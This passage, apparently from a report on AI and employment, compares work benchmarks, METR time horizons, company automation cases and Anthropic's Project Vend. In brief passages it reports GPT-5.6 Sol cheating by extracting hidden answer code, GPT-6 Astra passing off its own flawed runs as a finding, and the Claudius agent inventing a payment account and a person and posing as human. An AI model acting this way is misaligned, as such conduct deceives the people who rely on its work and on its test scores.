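The index also measures savings with what Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if clients use the cheapest acceptable version of each. If an AI successfully completes one of ten $200 projects for $50, the total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,850, so autoflation is 7.5%.

This calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if clients knew in advance which projects the AI could do. A client who doesn't know has to pay for an attempt and then, if it fails, for the professional as well. Trying the AI first saves money only if:

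project price > cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success

With a 15.8% chance of success, an attempt that costs $50 is worthwhile only for projects priced above about $316. An attempt that uses Fable 5's full $150 budget is worthwhile only for projects priced above about $949. The median project is priced at only $200. The client must also spend time checking the result, and the chance of success may be lower for expensive projects.

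Failures would matter less if an AI could reliably catch them. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of four earlier agents' work, matching the human graders. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human graders accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, but its scores for the two new ones were two to three times the human graders' scores.

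The judge had the same weakness as the agents it assessed. To catch GPT-5.5's misleading bathroom picture, it would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it. If an employer relied on such a judge to approve work, more than half of the submissions it approved from either model would be unacceptable, even if it accepted every submission that the human graders did.

### Benchmarks based on office work

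OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses more conventional office work. It covers 44 well-paid knowledge-work occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (*GDPval*, 2025). People in these occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

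In one task, an account manager prepares a price quotation for medical equipment from a customer's request and a spreadsheet. In another, a service representative at a government agency answers an email about a retirement savings plan. This task is the closest to the support analyst's work. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

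By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard*, an independent version that uses only the 220 public tasks, has a top score of 79.9%, which may not be comparable with the 74%.

OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. An employer can't work out from this gain how often either model's work matches a professional's.

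Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI, built APEX-Agents to test agents on tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take experts about two hours, but the agent must first find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files from other projects. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, working from a folder that also contains another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU.

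The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now reports scores for Claude Fable 5.1 of 55.7% on the investment-banking tasks and 65.4% in another role. Much of the progress came in less than a year, as it did on the Remote Labor Index.

Agents' Last Exam, from researchers at Berkeley, tests multi-step professional assignments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it among its tests of computer use. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. But Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's excludes nine in which a fallback model did some of the work. The comparison also uses partial credit, as TheAgentCompany does, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent finished many assignments.

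Even together, such tests cover only part of what people do at work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* compares agent benchmarks with a list of human work activities. GDPval had the best coverage, at 47.8%, and all the benchmarks combined reached 56.5%.

### Why do the scores differ so much?

Brand and Burnham compared three of the benchmarks for Epoch AI in February 2026, when the best scores were 4%, 30% and 74%.

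| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of work** | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D | Banking, consulting and law | Mostly research and writing |
| **Origin of tasks** | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI | Experts wrote them |
| **Information supplied** | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
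| **Average time for a person** | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| **Grading** | People compare it with a professional's work | AI checks it against a list of facts | People compare it with a professional's work |
| **Best score, February 2026** | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Task length, the most obvious explanation, fits the results poorly. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet agents scored much lower on it than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on longer projects.

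The type of work explains more. AI models have had far more success with text than with 3D models or video, and an agent that makes a video has to watch it to notice that the sound and pictures don't match. The choice of tasks widened this gap. The Remote Labor Index left out most writing because AI was already good at it, while more than half of GDPval's tasks depend on research. Some of those may have become easier, because about 5% are written as if at a date that has since passed. One, for example, is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period still lay ahead, and a model can now look up what happened.

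GDPval's tasks also come with nearly everything the worker needs. Transformer reports that models did worse in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to work out what a client wants. APEX-Agents requires the agent to search for information, but someone has already defined the question.

The grading also differs. On GDPval, an expert can prefer the AI's quotation to a professional's even if both contain errors, so a win doesn't guarantee that a customer could use the AI's version. Brand and Burnham note that neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index explains in much detail how graders avoid being swayed by superficial qualities. The software that runs the agents may also lower some scores. APEX-Agents gave models 79 separate tools to manage, and Brand and Burnham suspect that a coding agent such as Claude Code would do better.

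### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on their own work. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his job and considered whether he would use the results.

The first task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model. Claude Code quickly made a working site, but it lacked some features and many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. The second was to write an article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5 received two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, but Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made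 up the footnotes.

Agents have improved at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. The researchers gave six models 11 tasks drawn from the staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet.

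The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

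A score of 65% counts as a failed task because Epoch AI would reject or revise such work from an employee. GPT-6 Astra's experiment might satisfy many items on a checklist, but its main finding would mislead anyone who relied on it. If a model had a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it would meet all ten in only 1.3% of attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each one.

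An AI that meets 65% of a task's requirements may save an employee less than 65% of her time, or even slow her down. Suppose a task takes her four hours, and checking the AI's version takes one. If the 35% of requirements it missed account for 35% of the work, she spends another 1.4 hours on them and saves 1.6 hours. But if they are the hard ones and account for 80% of the work, she spends 3.2 hours fixing them. Her total is then 4.2 hours, 12 minutes longer than doing the task herself. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models did meet more of the easier requirements.

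Poor work can also create problems for the people who receive it. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 US workers, 40% said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The staff now partly automate this step in their daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test useful but lowers the average score. If Epoch AI keeps doing this, the score could stay near 65% while AI does more of the staff's work.

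In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although the two newest scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

### Would a perfect score mean that AI can do the job?

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on all three benchmarks they reviewed would not mean AI could replace whole remote employees. Each task starts with one fixed set of instructions and ends with one submission. Nobody changes their mind halfway through, and the agent doesn't have to know the company's policies or plans. A perfect score would therefore be evidence that AI can do many remote tasks, but very little evidence that it can hold a job. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful for delegated tasks as scores rise, as coding agents have for programmers,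 while people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

GDPval gives this argument some support. Ho points out that models matched the benchmark's human experts soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Slow adoption could also explain some of this, so this evidence doesn't prove that the models would fail at the rest of the task.

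Ho also expects the hardest part of a job to change as AI improves. Epoch AI's podcast hosts used to prepare by writing questions in advance. If AI writes better questions than they do, the hosts will still have to follow the guest's answers and respond with good questions, which no benchmark of question-writing would have included.

People who put more weight on the benchmarks reply that the trend matters more than the current level. The Center for AI Safety argues that the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year directly shows how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Jones that people and AI together would at first do better than either alone, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone".

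Mazeika and colleagues also answer Ho's point about new bottlenecks. A calculator could do only arithmetic, so the people it replaced could move to other work. An AI that could do every kind of remote project, without special training for the test, would probably have general abilities that let it learn the new work too. This argument is plausible for skills such as planning or checking one's own work, but less convincing for knowledge that exists only inside one company, which an agent can't acquire from projects that come with all the necessary files.

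The trend is also too short to predict when agents will complete most of the projects. It covers only about eight months, during which the tools and budgets changed too. Over the next eight months, the score would reach 100% if it grew by the same factor again, but only 29% if it rose by the same number of percentage points. A common compromise is an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow at a constant rate. That curve gives 58%. Two scores aren't enough to determine which curve is right, and all three predict performance only on projects that one person can finish without speaking to the client.

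## Can AI task time horizons be converted into jobs?

The Remote Labor Index covers less than a year of progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a much longer record of the length of tasks AI can complete. Its results are in hours, so they can be compared with a working week or month, but that comparison is not necessarily a forecast about jobs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

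A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon isn't how long the AI spends working.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person between one second and 30 hours. For example, picking out a certain type of file takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and software marked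 the results.

For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its chance of success against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes every doubling of length count equally, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. An equivalent way to write the curve is:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 and the chance of success is 80%. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

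### The latest values

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

As of January, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures are approximate because in March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that affected them.

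METR's task set now has few tasks that the best models can't do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added the warning along with its measurement of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

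Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest estimate is also the least relevant to employment, because real work rarely includes a hidden answer that a model could copy.

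### How hours become months of employment

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so people often assume that an AI with a 167-hour time horizon can do a month of an employee's work and is therefore close to being able to hold the job.

Kwa and colleagues used 167 hours, about one month of work, as the milestone for their extrapolation. They cited Richard Ngo's idea of a "1-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. Ngo argued that such an AI would necessarily outperform people at work such as founding startups and writing large software applications. Kwa and colleagues also noted that new hires start to produce value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn about a company as a new employee does.

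They did not claim that their measurements could identify a 1-month AGI, because they had tested models only on software and research tasks. Others use the conversion more loosely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* described the 270-hour figure as "nearly seven full-time human work weeks". In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines partly by the ability to do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But under that definition the tasks are well defined and people direct the work, so the term covers less than an intern's job.

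METR says that even an 8-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the tasks it tests AI on come from a few fields and are much tidier than most paid work. The horizon also corresponds to what a newcomer can do, rather than what an experienced employee can do.

### What does the curve imply for a month of work?

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These numbers are for illustration, but the ratio between them is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found. They give *β* = ln 4 ÷ ln(16 ÷ 3.1), or about 0.84, and these chances of success:

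| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 167 hours | 12% |

The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the longest tasks in the original study took people about 30 hours. An AI with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would still fail at half of month-long tasks.

A month of employment may also consist of many short tasks. If the AI does 40 independent one-hour tasks and nobody checks them, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.912⁴⁰, or about 2.5%, compared with 32% for a single 40-hour task. In a long project, an agent can find and fix its own mistakes before it submits the result, whereas failing any one of the 40 short tasks means that they did not all succeed.

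But no employer expects a perfect record. The AI would fail an average of 3.5 of the 40 tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those failures somebody catches and whether another attempt fixes them. The table assumes that the AI gets one retry whenever a reviewer notices a failure.

| Arrangement | Tasks still wrong, out of 40 | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 3.5 | 2.5% |
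| Reviewer catches every failure, and each retry has a 91% chance of success | 0.3 | 73% |
| Reviewer catches 80% of failures, and each retry has a 91% chance of success | 0.9 | 38% |
| Reviewer catches every failure, but half of the failures are on tasks the AI can never do | 1.8 | 15% |

The last row is a real concern. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Retries help only with the remaining third. When a task is one the model always fails, the reviewer has to recognise that the AI won't succeed and do the task herself or give it to someone else.

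### Would anyone accept the work?

Software grades METR's tasks, but an employer needs work that people can use. In March, METR (2026) measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions. They weren't told whether AI or a person wrote each solution they reviewed.

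The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that their projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected solutions didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

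METR also calculated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon, which was about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact values are uncertain because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

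An earlier test gives a rough idea of how much revision such work needs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. Claude passed the automated tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four that had passed the tests, about a third of the original time. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

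This changes the value of the 40 one-hour tasks. In the original time-horizon study, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess a solution. At that rate, a reviewer could check all 40 in 2.3 hours and redo the 3.5 failures in another 3.5 hours, for a total of about 6 hours on a week's work. If each of the other solutions needed 20 minutes of finishing, the total would rise to 18 hours. She could then handle a little over twice as much work as without AI, compared with almost seven times as much if the solutions were ready to use. Newer models probably need less correction, but we can't tell how much less from a horizon measured by automated tests.

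OpenAI's data on its own researchers include this kind of help. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a brief hint or a major correction, so this share doesn't show how much time the agents saved the researchers.

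The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates may also look better than they should. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents mostly worked on coding, evaluations and troubleshooting, and did little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers still chose most of the tasks, even when an agent could spend hours on one.

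### Why isn't a year in a job a year-long task?

The hypothetical support analyst works about 2,000 hours a year and handles about 10,000 customer contacts. Most take minutes, and even a difficult investigation rarely takes more than an afternoon. METR would not count her year as a 2,000-hour task. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be divided among many people. A long task is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

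Judging by task length alone, an AI with a 16-hour horizon should already be able to do the analyst's job. She has no 167-hour tasks, so it doesn't need a 167-hour horizon. But unlike the maths problems, her contacts aren't independent. Her reports and her colleagues' advice depend on what she recorded about earlier contacts. She has to put an investigation aside when an angry client calls and resume it two days later when the engineer replies, by which time the refund rules may have changed.

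None of METR's tasks requires working with other people or agents, a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them, and the files and programs mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or unclear feedback. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The average success rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness, after allowing for task length.

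Knowledge of the organisation also changes how long a task takes. When METR gave contractors real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One repair took an employee 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the employees'. At 5 to 18 times, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about 50 minutes to 3 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR compared the two groups on only four problems, so the ratio is very rough.

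The same method can be used to measure people's time horizons. METR's contractors, professionals with about five years' experience on average, had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up on hard tasks early. Still, the result shows that a person with a short measured horizon can hold a job for years. Employees can ask for help, return to a problem the next day or pass it to a colleague.

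### Are longer tasks always harder for AI?

The conversion also depends on agents succeeding less often as tasks get longer. They do on METR's software tasks, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects by how long the professionals had taken, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The center concluded that time-horizon analysis doesn't suit this mixture of work.

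Some of the projects, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current AI, while AI can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. A graphic designer's job may contain both kinds of work, so her employer could not tell from a time horizon of a week or a month which parts AI could do.

This result doesn't rule out time horizons within each kind of work. If the longer projects include more coding and the shorter ones more audio, success could fall with length within each kind but not across the whole index. The agents also completed so few projects that a modest effect of length would be hard to detect.

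METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI could therefore have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in some other part of the same job.

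### What can a horizon support in a forecast?

People who use time horizons in forecasts can accept most of these objections and still argue that the trend is informative. If real work is harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor, the same progress arrives later. For example, if the maintainers' standard cuts horizons to a sixth, AI needs about 2.6 more doublings, which would take about eight months at the growth rate since 2024 or 17 months at the rate since 2019. A change in the growth rate matters much more. Starting from a 39-minute horizon, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving that starting point would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the time between doublings would delay it by 4.8 years.

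There is some evidence that the gap is roughly constant. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks. But the gap may be widening, because the share of solutions that maintainers accepted grew by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the share that passed the tests. METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes. None of these comparisons covers work as messy as most jobs.

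Defenders also reasonably argue that very long tasks require general skills. An agent can't finish a month-long software project without planning, noticing its mistakes and finding information it lacks, and all of these would help in a job. Employers could also afford several AI attempts at a task, because more than 80% of successful runs in the 2025 study cost less than a tenth of what an expert would have charged. As with the freelance projects, the argument about general skills is weaker for knowledge of the organisation, because METR's tasks supply almost everything the agent needs. The onboarding comparison is also imprecise, because the source that Kwa and colleagues cite gives a range of a few weeks to more than a year.

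A time horizon can therefore help forecast delegated work, such as when AI will complete half of the self-contained software projects that take a newcomer a week. A forecast about jobs also needs other evidence, such as how much of the job consists of these projects, how much review they need and whether AI is equally good at the rest. For a freelance programmer who receives complete instructions, a forecast about tasks may be close to a forecast about the job. For the support analyst, whose tasks are already short, a longer horizon would add little. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

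## What has happened when firms gave AI the work of employees?

Since early 2024, some firms have given AI systems work that is much messier than the tasks in METR's tests, most often in customer service. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has talked about the results far more openly than most employers have.

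### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched them on customer satisfaction. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. These are the company's own figures, published while it was cutting costs ahead of a stock-market listing.

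The 700 agents worked for outside suppliers, not for Klarna. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski explained that Klarna bought customer service from these suppliers and now needed a little over 2,000 agents, down from an average of 3,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. Klarna could therefore buy less work without dismissing any of its own employees. The suppliers may have dismissed the agents or moved them to other clients.

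The assistant took two-thirds of the chats, but 700 agents are only 23% of 3,000. If 700 people had shared the 2.3 million conversations, each would have handled about 3,300 a month, or 20 an hour. Either the conversations must have been short or agents must have handled several at once. People kept the harder chats and any work that didn't come through chat. A company that counted only chats would have greatly overestimated how many agents it could do without.

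In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that customers must always be able to reach a person, and that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation" factor, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna started a pilot with remote agents on what it called an "Uber-type" model. It meant these agents to eventually replace its outsourced ones, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, and it still expected its own workforce to shrink. Many news reports nevertheless described the pilot as a return to human workers after AI had replaced them. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that Siemiatkowski denied reversing course on AI.

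By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna's assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). So even in the most famous reversal, the assistant is still doing work that employees used to do, at least by the company's account. Klarna gave up the idea that customers would rarely need a person, but it kept automating routine chats.

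In February 2026, Klarna reported that its own workforce had shrunk by 49% since the end of 2022 while its revenue had grown by 104%, and it credited AI. Klarna stopped most hiring outside engineering in late 2023, so much of the reduction came from not replacing people who left. Employees stay about five years on average, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, a company that hires nobody loses nearly half of them in three years (0.8³ = 0.51 remain).

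A hiring freeze can thus shrink a workforce by this much whether or not AI does the work of the people who leave. Klarna's growth suggests that it wasn't badly short of staff, and AI may well be part of the reason. But revenue can grow without a matching increase in work, and Klarna may have had more people than it needed in 2022. After investors' mood changed that year, it dismissed about 800 people, none of them customer service agents, before it had the AI assistant.

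### A reversal at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it had not adequately considered all the relevant factors when it decided it no longer needed the jobs.

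Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week doesn't obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are 333 hours of work, or about nine full-time jobs. To fill 45 jobs of 38 hours a week, each call would have to take 51 minutes. The bank may have expected other savings, but it seems to have treated a bot that took some of the calls as if it had taken over the jobs of the people who answer them.

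### Cases from 2026

Recent cases are harder to judge because companies usually announce cuts before they know the results. In July 2026, the payments company Visa announced a 7% staff cut as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Neither announcement shows that AI can already do the work.

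A smaller case comes closer to direct replacement. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of 12 utilization review nurses after adopting software from Datavant. These nurses check whether care is necessary and whether insurers will cover it. Their union said Montefiore was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Under a new contract, such a replacement would require the hospital to meet with the union, so both sides had a stake in how the cuts were described. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes the dispute but could not establish which product the hospital used.

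If the union is right, software replaced a whole group of employees who mostly reviewed records. That would be a stronger example than Klarna's, though a narrow one. Nobody has published figures on how accurate the software's reviews are, or on how much work moved to the nurses and doctors who remain.

### Project Vend

Companies rarely publish an AI agent's individual decisions, so it's hard to tell why a replacement worked or failed. Anthropic published them for *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge.

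Claudius did several individual tasks well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told some customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius announced it would end discounts, then resumed them within days.

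Claudius also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, as if it were human. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business, but thought that better instructions and tools could fix many of the failures.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, supports this. The agent ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had a customer database, a better web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

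Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius to its targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suspected that it was a poor supervisor because it ran on the same model as Claudius and so had the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and sold company merchandise, did better, perhaps because its role was clearer.

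Some serious mistakes remained. Claudius was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It offered someone a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic put a version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked the AI into giving away almost everything, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

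These models are now well behind the best ones, so the list of errors is a poor guide to what a current agent would do. The reasons for the improvement are more likely to still apply. Much of it came from tools and procedures that people designed after watching the agent fail, which is more adjustment than a shop owner would expect to make for a new manager. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures at the same time, so no one can tell from the results how much each contributed.

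### Why are layoffs blamed on AI weak evidence?

The most widely quoted figures on AI and job losses come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts employers announce and sorts them by reason. Between January and November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of the total, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 cuts to AI.

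The monthly figures varied far more than AI's abilities could have. The table's figures for June and for August to October come from subtracting published totals, so later revisions could change them slightly.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October (three months together) | 8,688 | 6% |
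| November | 20,992 | 28% |

Layoffs attributed to AI fell in August and rose in November for reasons other than a change in AI's abilities. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and employers' reasons for mentioning AI change. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, points out that naming AI in a layoff announcement can please investors but drive away employees. The companies involved also changed. In November, they included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

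The count relies on what employers say. Challenger's firm listed Visa's cuts under AI because Visa mentioned it, and listed Montefiore's under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The firm also counts all the cuts a company announces, even if they are spread over several years, so some of the 142,393 people may still have their jobs.

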